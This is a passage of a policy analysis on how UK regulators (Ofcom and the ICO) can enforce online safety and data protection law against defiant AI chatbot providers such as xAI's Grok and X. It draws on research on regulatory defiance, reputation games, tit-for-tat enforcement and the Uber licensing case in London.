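In its memorandum, the government defends taking such a broad power mainly by arguing that the technology changes too quickly to wait for another suitable bill, and that ministers could not write detailed duties until they had consulted and gathered evidence. Critics accept that there is a problem, but one quoted in Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* objected to using such "wide-ranging powers" to solve it. A minister will be able to rewrite much of an Act of Parliament, and Parliament will normally only be able to accept or reject the result. The argument about speed also looks weaker now that the government has taken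 more than seven months to begin consulting, although nobody has shown that a separate bill would have been faster.

### What other authorities can reach

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, does not have to decide whether Grok is a search engine. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, and altering it is a use of that data whether or not anyone shares the result. On 3 February the ICO (2026) announced formal investigations into X Internet Unlimited Company and X.AI LLC, the xAI company behind Grok. It is examining whether they used personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they built in safeguards against harmful altered images. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *X marks the spot*, calls this "arguably the more straightforward regulatory path", which seems right for the standalone Grok.

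Data protection law also has a gap. A sexual image of an invented child may use no real person's data, so the ICO might have nothing to investigate. The image would still be illegal, and police and prosecutors can pursue the person who made it. The 2026 Act also creates offences of making or supplying tools for generating child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) notes that these offences apply to companies as well as individuals. They are aimed largely at specialised models and nudification tools, and it is not obvious that a prosecutor could use them against a general-purpose chatbot that some people misuse.

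| Conduct | Ofcom, under the current Act | ICO |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's account on X posts an illegal sexual image of a real person | Can examine how X assessed the risk, prevented such images and removed them | Can examine both companies' use of the person's data |
| The standalone Grok makes the same image in a private session | Cannot act on the image's illegality; may be able to require age checks | Can examine xAI's use of the person's data |
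| The standalone Grok makes a sexual image of an invented child | Cannot act on the image's illegality; may be able to require age checks | Probably cannot act on the image itself |
| A companion bot shows pornographic pictures to a child | Can enforce age checks | Can act only if the provider misuses personal data, such as the child's |

Since both regulators are investigating X's provider, they need to avoid punishing it twice for the same conduct. The sensible way to do this is for each to penalise a different failure, even when both failures involve the same image. Suppose Grok alters a woman's photograph without a lawful basis, and X then leaves the result online after she reports it. The ICO can penalise the unlawful use of her photograph, and Ofcom can penalise the slow removal.

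The difficult part is section 22 of the Online Safety Act, which requires a provider to have particular regard to privacy law when it designs its safety measures. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* (2026) lists this duty among those in the X case, and Ofcom kept it when it narrowed the investigation in October. If both regulators concluded that X had ignored people's privacy when it introduced image editing, they would be describing much the same failure under different laws. One of them should take the lead, and the other should drop the point or, if it has a good reason to continue, take the first penalty into account when setting a proportionate further fine. They should settle this before either sends its provisional findings, because the provider will compare the two documents.

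### Threatening what the law does not allow

The worst mistake for a regulator or minister at this step is to threaten a sanction that the law does not allow. In January 2026 Liz Kendall, as Technology Secretary, said she "would remind xAI" that the Act includes "the power to block services", in a statement reprinted alongside Ofcom's announcement of the X investigation. Ofcom could in principle ask a court to use that power against X, which xAI owned. But Kendall named xAI, and less than a month later Ofcom said it could not investigate xAI's standalone chatbot for creating illegal images. Anyone who had taken her to mean that Ofcom could block the Grok app over those images would have been wrong.

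The UK government made a similar promise in February to force all chatbot providers to follow the illegal content duties "or face the consequences of breaking the law". This was a reasonable statement of what ministers planned to do, but it had little force as a warning to providers of standalone chatbots, because those duties did not yet apply to them.

A provider can exploit such a threat by carrying on as before. If nothing happens, it has public proof that the authorities were bluffing, and it may reasonably discount the next threat even if that one is lawful. If the regulator does try to act, the provider can challenge the decision in court and win on the question of scope, without having to defend its product. It can then present the ruling as a vindication. A company that already calls regulation censorship can also support that charge by pointing to an official who claimed powers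 that Parliament never granted.

The provider can also move the troublesome feature to wherever the law is weakest. X's first curbs in January left the standalone app's image tools untouched. This does not show that anyone was trying to avoid the Act, but it shows that the legal position can change completely while the user's experience barely changes. A provider could also remove a sharing function or switch off web search, then argue that the Act no longer covered its chatbot.

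Ofcom should not respond by reading the Act as broadly as possible. Companies, including rude ones, must be able to predict what the law requires of them. The lawyer Graham Smith reports complaints that Ofcom interprets the Act too narrowly, but in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (2026) he also warns, for the sake of that predictability, against handing Ofcom a "litigation-proof cudgel". Before Ofcom threatens anything, it should be able to name the service, the provider, the content, the duty and the sanction Parliament attached to that duty. If it cannot, it can still ask the company questions, pass evidence to the ICO or the police, and tell ministers about the gap in the law.

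## Reading the provider's motives and answering ridicule

Once Ofcom knows that the law covers a service, it should try to work out why the provider is defying it. One company may ignore a letter because it thinks Ofcom has misjudged its case, and might cooperate if somebody listened. Another may ignore the same letter because it thinks a British regulator has no authority over it. A warning that persuades the first company to comply may have no effect on the second, or make it more defiant.

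### Five postures

The psychologist Valerie Braithwaite (2009), in *Defiance in Taxation and Governance*, studies the attitudes people adopt towards an authority, which she calls motivational postures. A posture is partly a feeling and partly a signal about how much influence the authority has. She describes five:

- commitment, which means sharing the goals of the rules and trying to do better than they require;
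- capitulation, which means doing what the authority asks, mostly to avoid trouble, without thinking much about the purpose;
- resistance, which means seeing the authority as unfair or oppressive and pushing back;
- disengagement, which means no longer caring what the authority thinks or does;
- game-playing, which means keeping to the wording of the law while defeating its purpose.

Braithwaite and her colleagues found the first four by analysing what nursing-home directors said about inspections. She added game-playing when she later studied tax, where lawyers and accountants sell clients ways around unclear rules. The postures can coexist, so a director might resent an inspector and still believe in the standards.

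Braithwaite also distinguishes two kinds of defiance. Resistant defiance means objecting to how an authority behaves while accepting that it has authority. Dismissive defiance means denying that the authority has any claim to be obeyed, and shows up as disengagement or game-playing. She words the dismissive message as "You have no right to expect subservience of me."

In the nursing homes, compliance among resistant managers improved where they saw the inspectors as cooperative and where the inspectors saw no need to intervene. Among disengaged managers, compliance got worse whatever the inspectors did. These are correlations, and inspectors may have left alone the homes that were about to improve anyway. Still, they suggest that a regulator can reduce resistance by listening, but should expect listening to help much less with a company that has disengaged.

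### Signs in a company's conduct

Braithwaite measured postures with questionnaires. Ofcom can't expect a company it is investigating to answer one candidly, so it has to infer the posture from the company's conduct. The signs below follow from her definitions, but nobody has tested them as a diagnostic tool.

| Posture | Letters to the regulator | Product changes | Court filings |
|---|---|---|---|
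| Commitment | Reports its own faults and asks detailed questions | Fixes the fault everywhere and checks that the fix works | Rare, and confined to real uncertainties |
| Capitulation | Asks what the regulator wants and agrees to it | Makes the listed changes and no others | Settles, or does not contest the case |
| Resistance | Answers, but complains about fairness or asks for reasons | Complies under protest, or holds back the disputed change | Challenges a particular decision or procedure |
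| Disengagement | Sends nothing, or something automatic or empty | Makes none in response to the regulator | Does not appear, and ignores the result |
| Game-playing | Answers at length without answering the question | Meets the wording of a demand and leaves the harm in place | Argues that a small redesign takes the service outside the law |

A lawsuit against Ofcom is not good evidence of dismissive defiance, because a company that asks a judge to overturn a fine accepts that the judge can decide the matter. Even a company that denies Ofcom's jurisdiction may be sincere, and it may be right. How the company behaves if it loses is better evidence of whether it is being dismissive.

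Silence is ambiguous too, because the company may just be badly run. Robert Kagan and John Scholz proposed in 1984 that regulators distinguish companies that calculate whether breaking the law pays, companies that object on principle, and companies that are incompetent. When Braithwaite's team looked for these categories in the nursing-home study, they found that inspectors rated homes on a single scale from "bad apple" to "good apple", without separating the calculating from the incompetent. Ofcom could easily make the same mistake with a small foreign provider, so it should check that its letter reached somebody able to answer it.

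X and xAI show several postures at once. Musk is dismissive in public, since to call a government "fascist" is to deny that it deserves obedience. But X has answered Ofcom on time, restricted Grok's image tools and made public commitments, which looks more like capitulation or resistance. Its first restriction, which did not cover the standalone app, could be game-playing, and xAI's silence before the Hamburg court could be disengagement.

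The mixture arises partly because different people produce each kind of evidence. The owner posts, lawyers write the letters and engineers change the product. Ofcom should give the posts the least weight because they are aimed at an audience. Braithwaite points out that people who publicly defy an authority want to look admirable and often present themselves as fighting an injustice. A company can do that on its social network while its lawyers quietly work through Ofcom's questions.

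Treating resistance as dismissal is a serious mistake. Suppose a company complains that four days is too short to collect the data Ofcom wants. If Ofcom takes this as contempt and refuses to discuss it, it may lose an answer it could have had in ten days. The refusal also gives the company reason to think that complaining is useless, and Braithwaite thinks people move from resistant to dismissive defiance when they decide that the whole system is unjust.

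### When a sanction makes things worse

The American criminologist Lawrence Sherman (1993), in *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance*, argued that a punishment can reduce later offending, increase it or have no effect, depending on the offender and the setting. His theory tries to explain the increases. As Bouffard and Piquero (2010), in *Defiance Theory and Life Course Explanations of Persistent Offending*, set it out, defiance is a rise in offending caused by "a proud, shameless reaction" to a sanction, and it requires four conditions:

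- the offender thinks the sanction is unfair;
- the offender has weak bonds to the society that imposes it;
- the offender feels that the sanction condemns them as a person and not just what they did;
- the offender refuses to acknowledge any shame.

The bonds matter because they give people something to lose. Someone with strong bonds who thinks a punishment unfair may still accept the shame and stop offending. If they reject the shame, Sherman expected the punishment to make no difference. Someone with weak bonds who rejects the shame has little reason to hold back, and turns the shame into anger at whoever imposed the punishment.

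Bouffard and Piquero tested the theory on 212 men born in Philadelphia in 1945, all of whom had had contact with the police. Of the 109 who thought the police had treated them fairly, 52% had at least one further contact. Of the 34 who felt unfairly treated or stigmatised and had weak bonds, but accepted the shame, 79% did. After allowing for race, IQ and earlier misbehaviour, their odds of further contact were nearly three times those of the men who felt fairly treated.

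Sherman's theory predicts the worst outcome for men who met all the conditions and denied the shame. Their figure was 67%, but there were only 12 of them, too few to show much either way. The measures were also crude. Men were classed as having weak bonds if they had dropped out of high school, and as denying shame if they said they had feared nothing after the first contact. The results give some support to the idea that perceived unfairness and weak bonds are a bad combination, but the role of shame remains unclear.

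A foreign provider could plausibly meet Sherman's conditions, since it may have no British staff, few British customers and an owner who is proud of the fight. X is less detached because it has many British users and sells advertising. Ofcom can do little about a company's ties to Britain or its owner's pride, but it has considerable control over whether its procedure is fair and whether it condemns the conduct or the company.

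### Evidence from taxpayers

Much of the evidence on defiance of regulators comes from Australia, where in 1998 the tax office began a crackdown on mass-marketed avoidance schemes. It wrote to tens of thousands of investors, told them they had broken the law and gave them two weeks to pay. The average bill was reportedly more than A$75,000. Many investors said their accountants had sold them the schemes as legitimate, and they particularly resented the implication that they were cheats. Most refused to pay. After a parliamentary inquiry criticised the tax office's heavy-handed tactics, the office waived penalties and interest to end the dispute.

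Murphy and Harris (2007), in *Shaming, Shame and Recidivism*, analysed the 652 usable replies to a survey sent to a random sample of these investors before the final settlement offer. People who felt the tax office had treated them with respect reported less evasion afterwards, with a simple correlation of −0.21. In the full model, which included their emotional reactions, the direct effect was −0.13, meaning that someone one standard deviation higher on the respect scale scored 0.13 standard deviations lower on evasion. The model explained 7% of the variation in evasion.

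The effect was real but small, and the direction of causation is uncertain. The survey measured everything at once, and people who planned to keep evading tax might have been more inclined to describe the tax office as disrespectful. Respondents also reported their own evasion, which some would have hidden.

An experiment by Michael Wenzel, which Murphy and Harris also describe, is better evidence of cause. The tax office randomly assigned 2,052 small businesses that had missed a filing deadline to receive one of three reminder letters. The standard letter emphasised penalties, one alternative was more considerate, and the other explained why the tax office was pursuing the matter. Both alternatives led more businesses to file and produced fewer complaints. Murphy and Harris don't give the size of the difference, and filing a late form is a much smaller concession than redesigning a product,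 but improving a letter costs almost nothing.

Fair treatment seems to reduce resistant defiance but not dismissive defiance. Murphy (2016), in *Turning defiance into compliance with procedural justice*, followed tax offenders and people who had dealt with the police, and found this pattern over time. Valerie Braithwaite (2025), in *Trust Norms, Distrust, and Worst-Case Defiance in the COVID-19 Pandemic*, concluded from Australian survey data that trust is central to dealing with resistant defiance and less relevant to dismissive defiance.

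Murphy found that the link between fair treatment and reported compliance was about as strong among dismissive people as among others, so the results don't support the idea that courtesy is wasted on dismissive people. They apparently kept rejecting the authority while doing more of what it asked, and a regulator should be content with that.

Studies conflict on whether the threat of punishment increases compliance. Murphy, Bradford and Jackson (2016), in *Motivating compliance behavior among offenders*, surveyed 359 tax offenders three times and found that those who saw a higher risk of punishment complied slightly less. Braithwaite and Reinhart (2013), in *Deterrence, Coping Styles and Defiance*, also used data collected over time, and found that people who expected punishment evaded less tax. They argue that the effect of a threat depends on how people cope with it, since it can make them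 think about what is right or feel oppressed. Neither result justifies giving up on punishment, but they make it risky to assume that a bigger threat will produce more compliance.

### From people to companies

A company doesn't feel shame, and a large one has lawyers to keep anger out of its decisions. Its directors may simply compare the cost of compliance with the likely fine. The criminologist Michael Levi has argued that white-collar offenders may care more about business prospects than about shame, which distance and social position protect them from. *Procedural Fairness and Tax Compliance* (Hartner, Rechberger and colleagues, 2008) found that fair treatment reduced defiance partly by strengthening people's identification with their country. This effect may be weaker for a company in California, which has no British identity to strengthen.

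The nursing-home research, by contrast, was about organisations, and directors' postures helped predict whether their homes met the standards at inspections. In other work on the same industry, Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite found that compliance improved most under inspectors who expressed strong disapproval along with respect and forgiveness. It fell under those who stigmatised managers and under those who tolerated breaches. In a study of corporate crime that Bouffard and Piquero cite, people considering whether to break a law they thought unfair counted the chance to challenge it as a benefit.

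A nursing home is a small organisation whose director deals with the inspector in person, so the findings are most useful for small providers and for large companies that one person dominates. Musk's reaction to a sanction may therefore matter more than a chief executive's would at a company with a strong board. But his staff answer the information notices, and they may be more worried about a fine than he is. It seems reasonable to follow the advice on fair treatment, which takes little effort and carries little risk, but to be much more cautious about predicting how a particular company will react.

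### Other firms are watching

Ridicule breaks no rule, and a regulator could ignore it if it regulated only that company. But other providers can see the mockery and will notice how the regulator responds. If a company publicly dares Ofcom to act on a breach and Ofcom does nothing, other providers may decide that they can ignore their duties too.

Economists have studied this problem through a game about a chain store. The store has branches in many towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open. The store can then start a price war, which hurts both sides, or put up with the competition. If a regulator takes the place of the store, and firms deciding whether to defy it take the place of the rivals, the payoffs that Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, use look like this:

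| What happens | Firm's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The firm complies | 0 | *a* (more than 1) |
| The firm defies and the regulator lets it go | *b* (between 0 and 1) | 0 |
| The firm defies and the regulator pursues it | *b* − 1 | −1 |

If the firm expects the regulator to pursue it with probability *q*, defiance is worth *b* − *q* on average, so the firm will defy the regulator whenever *q* is less than *b*.

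The German economist Reinhard Selten showed in 1978 that this leads to an odd result. Suppose there are 20 firms. When the last one defies the regulator, no other firm is left to deter, so the regulator does better by letting it go. Everyone knows this in advance, so pursuing the 19th firm can't frighten the 20th, and the regulator should let the 19th go as well. *Reputation and Repeated Games* explains that the same argument works back to the first firm. A perfectly rational regulator would therefore never pursue anybody. This is called the chain-store paradox because it seems obvious that, in practice, being tough early would deter other firms.

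Kreps and Wilson resolved the paradox by adding uncertainty. Suppose the firms think there is a small probability, *p*, that the regulator is "tough", meaning that it will pursue every breach, however expensive that is. An ordinary regulator then has a reason to act tough, because letting one firm off would show everyone that the regulator isn't tough.

A regulator needs surprisingly little reputation for toughness to deter a firm. Let *b* be 0.5, and let *p* be the probability that firms assign to the regulator being tough. Only a tough regulator would pursue the last firm, so that firm complies only if *p* is above 50%. Now suppose *p* is 30% when the second-last firm decides. An ordinary regulator wants the last firm to think it at least 50% likely that the regulator is tough. It can achieve this by pursuing the second-last firm often enough to bring the total chance of pursuit to 60%.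 Half of that 60% comes from the possibility that the regulator really is tough, so a last firm that saw the pursuit would put the probability of toughness at 50%. The second-last firm complies because a 60% chance of pursuit is enough to deter it.

In general, the total chance of pursuit is *p*/*b*, which exceeds *b* when *p* exceeds *b*². If *b* is 50%, *p* must be above 25% with two firms left, 12.5% with three, and only about 0.1% with ten. A slight suspicion that the regulator will always fight is therefore enough to make the early firms comply, provided no one has seen it back down.

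Milgrom and Roberts (1982) reached a similar conclusion about price wars in *Predation and Reputation*, using more detailed models of how businesses operate. A company may rationally lose money fighting one rival even when driving that rival out is not directly profitable, because the fight discourages others.

Ofcom can't behave exactly like the tough regulator in the game, because it has to act proportionately and may have good reasons to drop a weak case. The firms it regulates also differ, so a small pornography site may learn little from a case against X and more from one against another small site. The game still explains why it can matter to other firms when a company openly mocks Ofcom, as the message board 4chan has. The company is in effect predicting in public that Ofcom won't be tough, and other firms can see whether it is right.

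### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Ofcom is considering a case against a defiant company. The case will cost £2 million in staff and legal fees, and Ofcom expects to collect a £500,000 fine and see the company carry on as before. Taken alone, the case loses £1.5 million.

Forty other firms are deciding whether to spend £400,000 each on proper age checks. A firm without them would lose £1 million in fines, fees and lost business if Ofcom pursued it. A firm therefore expects to save money by going without the checks if it thinks the chance of pursuit is below 40%. The firms currently put that chance at 20%, which makes the expected loss £200,000, so none of them installs the checks.

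Ofcom brings the case, and ten of the 40 firms now put the chance at 60%. Their expected loss rises to £600,000, so they install the checks. If each set of checks prevents £700,000 of harm to children, the benefit after the firm's costs is £300,000, or £3 million across the ten firms. After subtracting the £1.5 million loss, the public is £1.5 million better off, even though the original company has not changed.

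The case needs five firms to change their minds to break even, and it loses £600,000 if only three do. A regulator knows less about how many firms would change their minds than about any other number in the calculation, and research on punishment gives some reason to estimate it low. John Braithwaite (2018) thinks failing to deter one offender might strengthen the deterrence of others, but only slightly. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, reports that deterrence often works but its effects are usually weak, and that the likelihood of punishment matters more than its speed or severity. So Ofcom would probably influence more firms by reliably bringing modest cases than by seeking one very large fine.

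The result also depends on whether the other firms can see what Ofcom did. A secret settlement might get the company to comply, but it would do little for Ofcom's reputation. If Ofcom loses in court or gives up halfway, the other firms may lower their estimates, leaving Ofcom worse off than if it had never started.

### Answering in public

If Ofcom replies to ridicule, it should address the company by its legal name, not the chatbot, and avoid replying under the chatbot's post. Arguing with Grok would entertain many people but put no pressure on X, and any user can ask the chatbot for another insult as soon as Ofcom answers.

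The reply should say which duty is at issue and what the company must do by when. Until Ofcom has made its final finding, it should say only that it suspects a breach. A suitable statement, for an imaginary company that has failed to produce a document, might read:

> We have asked Example AI Ltd to send us its risk assessment of its image tool by 5pm on 9 March. The request is legally binding, and we can fine the company if it does not answer.

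The statement doesn't mention the mockery, and it avoids calling the company rogue or shameless, which would help meet Sherman's condition about stigma. A respectful statement can still be clear about the problem, and the nursing homes did worse under tolerant inspectors. *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (Braithwaite, 2007) recommends respectful treatment together with "fairly directed and fully explained disapproval" of what the person did. For Ofcom, this means explaining why the missing risk assessment matters to the people in the pictures.

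Ofcom should never increase a sanction because of an insult. Besides the legal objection that mockery is protected expression, doing so would teach other firms that rudeness is what gets a company into trouble. A polite company with no age checks might then think it was safe from enforcement.

Even when the law allows a sanction, Ofcom should threaten it only if it is prepared to carry it out. In the chain-store game, a regulator that backs down once shows everyone that it isn't tough, so the remaining firms have no reason to fear it. A small penalty that Ofcom will certainly seek if the deadline passes is a better threat than a ban it might never get. When the deadline arrives, Ofcom should announce what happened, even if the company has complied.

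The opposing view is that this kind of restraint looks like weakness. Most people will see the joke and never read the case record. Ofcom's investigation of X was still open nine months after it began, and to outsiders a slow investigation can look like no investigation. Victims may feel that nobody is on their side, while the company gets to tell the story its own way. On this view, Ofcom should answer in the same style to show that it isn't afraid.

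The critics are right that long silences are a problem. Other firms can only judge Ofcom by what they see, and after months of nothing they may reasonably assume that it has given up. But a witty reply doesn't solve this, because a regulator that intends to do nothing can write one just as easily. Other firms learn more from steps that take the regulator some effort, such as issuing a provisional notice or fining a company for missing a deadline. Ofcom could publish a dated update after each step and give a rough date for the next one.

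The regulator should also correct a mocking post if it contains a false statement that people might act on, such as that Ofcom has dropped the case or that victims can no longer complain. One short correction with a link to the case record is enough.

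## Choosing the first sanction and the pace of escalation

Ofcom often can't tell at the start whether a company intends to cooperate, so it needs an approach that works tolerably well either way. A heavy first penalty may antagonise a company that would have cooperated, while a friendly letter gives a company that never meant to cooperate more time to carry on as before.

### The enforcement pyramid

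The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed such an approach in a 1992 book. Their theory, responsive regulation, holds that enforcement should begin with persuasion, harden when a firm resists and soften when it cooperates. They arranged the responses in an enforcement pyramid, with frequent persuasion at the base and rare, severe sanctions at the top. In Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, the steps above persuasion are a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty and the loss of the firm's licence. The steps can vary between industries, as long as there are several and each is harsher than the last.

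The main reason to start with persuasion is that punishment uses up a regulator's resources. Braithwaite says that a mining inspectorate that punishes every violation will spend more time in court than in mines. Punishment can also destroy the goodwill of managers who were trying to obey the law, and encourage an industry to share methods of fighting the regulator. But firms that care only about money will exploit a regulator that never does more than persuade, so the regulator also needs harsher sanctions.

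Ayres and Braithwaite thought that early persuasion would work better if the regulator held a very severe sanction in reserve, even if it hardly ever used it. They called such a regulator a "benign big gun". The idea came partly from a study of 96 Australian agencies, some of which had enormous powers, such as the central bank's power to take over other banks, and almost never used them. The study could not measure whether these agencies achieved better compliance than others, so it shows only that regulators can behave this way. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* later rejected the "big gun" as a general theory, because research on political uprisings found that adding violence to a peaceful campaign made it less effective. Violence in an uprising is very different from a fine or a website block, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a harsher maximum sanction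 always helps.

Intermediate sanctions may matter more than the most severe one. A broadcasting regulator whose only sanction is to take a station off the air can justify using it only in extraordinary cases, and every station knows this. Ofcom would be in a similar position if its only option were to ask a court to block X.

Some regulators have made up for weak powers by bluffing. In the 1980s the sociologist Keith Hawkins studied British water pollution inspectors, who could expect the courts to impose only tiny fines. The inspectors tried to make prosecution seem inevitable and talked about the humiliation of appearing in court. This might work on a factory manager who has never read the law, but it would not work on X, whose lawyers can look up what Ofcom can do.

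### Tit-for-tat

The political scientist John Scholz reached a similar conclusion in 1984 without assuming that firms have any goodwill. He treated regulation as a repeated game in which each side can cooperate or not. A cooperative regulator is flexible about details and holds back penalties, while a hostile one inspects closely and punishes. Under the tit-for-tat rule, the regulator cooperates in the first round and then copies what the firm did in the previous round. It therefore starts punishing when the firm cheats and stops as soon as the firm cooperates again.

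Suppose the firm's payoffs in each round are as follows:

| | Regulator cooperates | Regulator is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Firm cheats | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, the firm does better by cheating, whatever the regulator does. In a repeated game, it also has to consider how the regulator will respond. Let *d* be the firm's discount factor, the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round.

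A firm that always cooperates with a tit-for-tat regulator gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total. It has two alternatives to consider:

- It can cheat for ever. It gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation is at least as good if *d* is 1/2 or more.
- It can cheat, cooperate for one round while the regulator punishes it, and then cheat again. It gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 5/(1 − *d*²). Cooperation is at least as good if 3(1 + *d*) ≥ 5, which means that *d* is 2/3 or more.

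No other pattern of cheating beats both of these, so tit-for-tat sustains cooperation when the firm's discount factor is at least two-thirds.

The discount factor *d* depends on both the interest rate and the chance that there will be another round. At 10% a year, with rounds a year apart and another round certain, *d* is about 0.91, and most established companies would easily pass this test. If the firm sees only a 70% chance of dealing with the regulator again, *d* falls to about 0.64 and cheating becomes more profitable than complying. This is a problem with small foreign sites that can close and reopen under another name.

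The regulator's speed matters for the same reason. Suppose a firm's monthly discount factor is 0.95 because it thinks the product or the company's ownership might soon change. If the regulator responds within a month, the firm has a strong reason to cooperate. If each round lasts nine months, the discount factor for a round is 0.95⁹, or about 0.63, which is too low. A slow regulator can therefore lose the firm's cooperation even if its sanctions stay the same size.

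Tit-for-tat also fails if hostility doesn't hurt the firm. Suppose nobody collects the firm's fines, so its payoff from mutual hostility rises from 1 to 3. Cheating forever now gives it 5 in the first round and 3 in every later round, while cooperating gives it 3 in every round. Cheating is better by 2 however much the firm cares about the future, so no discount factor below 1 is enough to make it cooperate.

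| Firm's payoff from mutual hostility | Discount factor needed for cooperation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 |
| 3 | No value below 1 |

The condition doesn't change between 1 and 2, then quickly becomes harder to meet. A regulator's penalties can apparently be somewhat weak without discouraging cooperation, but a firm that is nearly as comfortable fighting as cooperating will cooperate only if it is extremely patient.

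The model doesn't account for mistakes. If Ofcom takes a software fault for cheating and responds harshly, the firm may retaliate by withholding information, and the two can keep punishing each other. The regulator can also cheat, as in Scholz's example of a factory that invents a cheaper way to cut pollution, where the regulator accepts the improvement but then insists on the expensive equipment as well. X would have less reason to fix things voluntarily if Ofcom treated every fix as an admission of guilt.

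### Tests and criticisms

The best-known direct test comes from Australia, where Christine Parker and Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen surveyed businesses about the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC). *An Empirical Study of the Implementation of Trade Practices Compliance Systems* describes their sample as 999 of the country's largest businesses by number of employees.

Nielsen and Parker, in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, asked how firms perceived the ACCC's reactions during an investigation. They compared the tit-for-tat version of responsive regulation theory with one they call "restorative justice", which puts more emphasis on dialogue and repairing harm. They found little sign of tit-for-tat. Where it did happen, there was a small amount of evidence that it improved behaviour, but not attitudes. The restorative approach was associated with better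 attitudes but not better behaviour.

These results support the pyramid less than its popularity would suggest, but they don't refute it. If the ACCC rarely practised tit-for-tat, the survey had few examples to detect an effect with. The firms were also describing their own conduct, and a firm that behaved well may remember the regulator as more responsive. In another analysis, Parker and Nielsen found that businesses that considered the ACCC both strong and fair had better compliance systems and attitudes. Seeing it as a threat had some influence on their systems. Only a minority saw it as responsive in the way the theory recommends.

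In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite lists later studies as evidence that the approach works. One of them, a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues, found the most consistent effects where regulators combined several kinds of intervention. This supports having a range of sanctions, but it doesn't show that a regulator should start with the mildest and work up.

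Parker described a different problem, the "compliance trap", in a 2006 article on the ACCC's pursuit of cartels that drew largely on interviews. A fine big enough to deter a cartel may be more than the company can pay, so the regulator tries to add moral pressure by telling executives that what they did was seriously wrong. If business and politicians don't agree that it was wrong, they see the regulator as unfair and lobby to weaken it. If the regulator avoids this conflict, nobody learns that the conduct is serious. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) makes a related argument, that the success of tit-for-tat depends on the regulator's ability to bring the law and people's moral views closer together.

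The trap suggests that Ofcom should choose carefully which issue to confront a company over first. Almost everyone agrees that a chatbot shouldn't make sexual images of children, so a company that fights Ofcom over them will find few allies. People agree much less about when hateful speech becomes illegal. If Ofcom had first confronted X over hateful speech, Musk's accusation of censorship would have persuaded more people.

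Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, object that the pyramid focuses too much on whether a firm is cooperating. They want regulators to respond as well to firms' attitudes and culture, the institutions around the regulator, how different regulatory tools interact, the regulator's own performance, and changes in any of these. For example, if a provider keeps breaking a rule because the rule doesn't fit AI products, harsher penalties won't fix the rule. They illustrate their argument with the British government's fisheries controls but don't test it statistically. The advice is sensible but demanding. A regulator that constantly reconsiders everything will be hard to predict, and the pyramid works as a warning partly because it is simple.

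### When to skip the lower steps

The most serious practical objection to patience is that the harm to victims continues while the regulator waits. If Grok had kept up the rate *Wired* counted in January around the clock, which is unlikely, it would have produced more than 100,000 further images of women in swimsuits or undress before a letter's four-day deadline expired. Many would have been legal, but a company cannot undo an illegal image of a child by cooperating later.

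The pyramid's defenders can reply, often correctly, that starting with persuasion is a presumption, not a rule, and that a letter may stop the harm sooner than a contested penalty. Ofcom also can't skip the provisional notice, however bad the case. But it can start higher up the pyramid by opening a formal investigation immediately, demanding documents with a short deadline, or preparing to ask a court for an interim order.

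It should do so when any of these applies:

- Serious harm is continuing and is hard to reverse.
- The provider has already had a clear warning about the same fault.
- The provider has hidden evidence or given false answers.
- Ofcom is unlikely to deal with the provider again, so the prospect of future rounds gives it no reason to cooperate.

A provider's dismissive posture may help Ofcom predict how the provider will respond, but it shouldn't by itself justify skipping a step. Silence justifies skipping one only once Ofcom knows that its letter arrived. If Ofcom skips a step, it may punish a company that would have complied. The more easily the company can stop the harm, the less Ofcom loses by giving it a day or two to do so.

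### Uber in London

Transport for London (TfL), which licenses the city's minicab firms, dealt with a defiant technology company, Uber, under a very different law. In March 2017 the *New York Times* revealed that Uber had used a tool called Greyball in some cities to identify officials trying to catch its drivers and show them a false version of the app, with cars that didn't exist. Uber said it had never used Greyball for this purpose in the UK.

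Uber's five-year London licence was due to expire that May. TfL gave Uber only four more months, and in September it refused to renew the licence, citing Uber's approach to reporting serious crimes, its checks on drivers, and its explanation of Greyball. More than half a million people signed a petition supporting Uber. Its new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, apologised for the company's mistakes, but Uber appealed and kept operating during the appeal.

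By the time a magistrate heard the appeal in June 2018, Uber had added independent directors to its UK board, limited drivers' hours and started reporting serious incidents to the police itself. It also accepted that TfL's refusal had been right. The court gave Uber a 15-month licence with conditions, including regular independent reports on its compliance.

The next problem was a technical flaw that had let unauthorised drivers put their photographs on other drivers' accounts and carry passengers on at least 14,000 trips. In September 2019 TfL granted Uber a licence for just two months, and in November it again refused to grant one. Uber introduced stricter document checks and used facial recognition to confirm who was driving. A court granted an 18-month licence in September 2020, and TfL granted one for 30 months in 2022.

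Licence length worked as a kind of pyramid. TfL could show more or less confidence in Uber by granting four, 15 or 30 months, and the threat of refusal was credible because Uber could see that TfL was willing to carry it out. Uber's behaviour changed after each refusal, although the refusals were not the only cause. Khosrowshahi had taken over only weeks before the first refusal, after a series of scandals, and would probably have changed some things anyway. The new identity checks suggest a stronger link, because they dealt directly with the fault TfL had identified.

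X doesn't need a licence under the Online Safety Act, so Ofcom has none to withdraw. Uber had to satisfy TfL or a court that it was a "fit and proper" operator, whereas Ofcom has to establish that X broke a particular duty. Uber's licence would have run out if TfL had done nothing, but X can operate indefinitely if Ofcom does nothing, so Ofcom can't use an approaching expiry date to put pressure on a company. The closest equivalent to refusing a licence under the Act is a court order blocking the service, which requires Ofcom to start the process and prove its case.

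### Ofcom's handling of X

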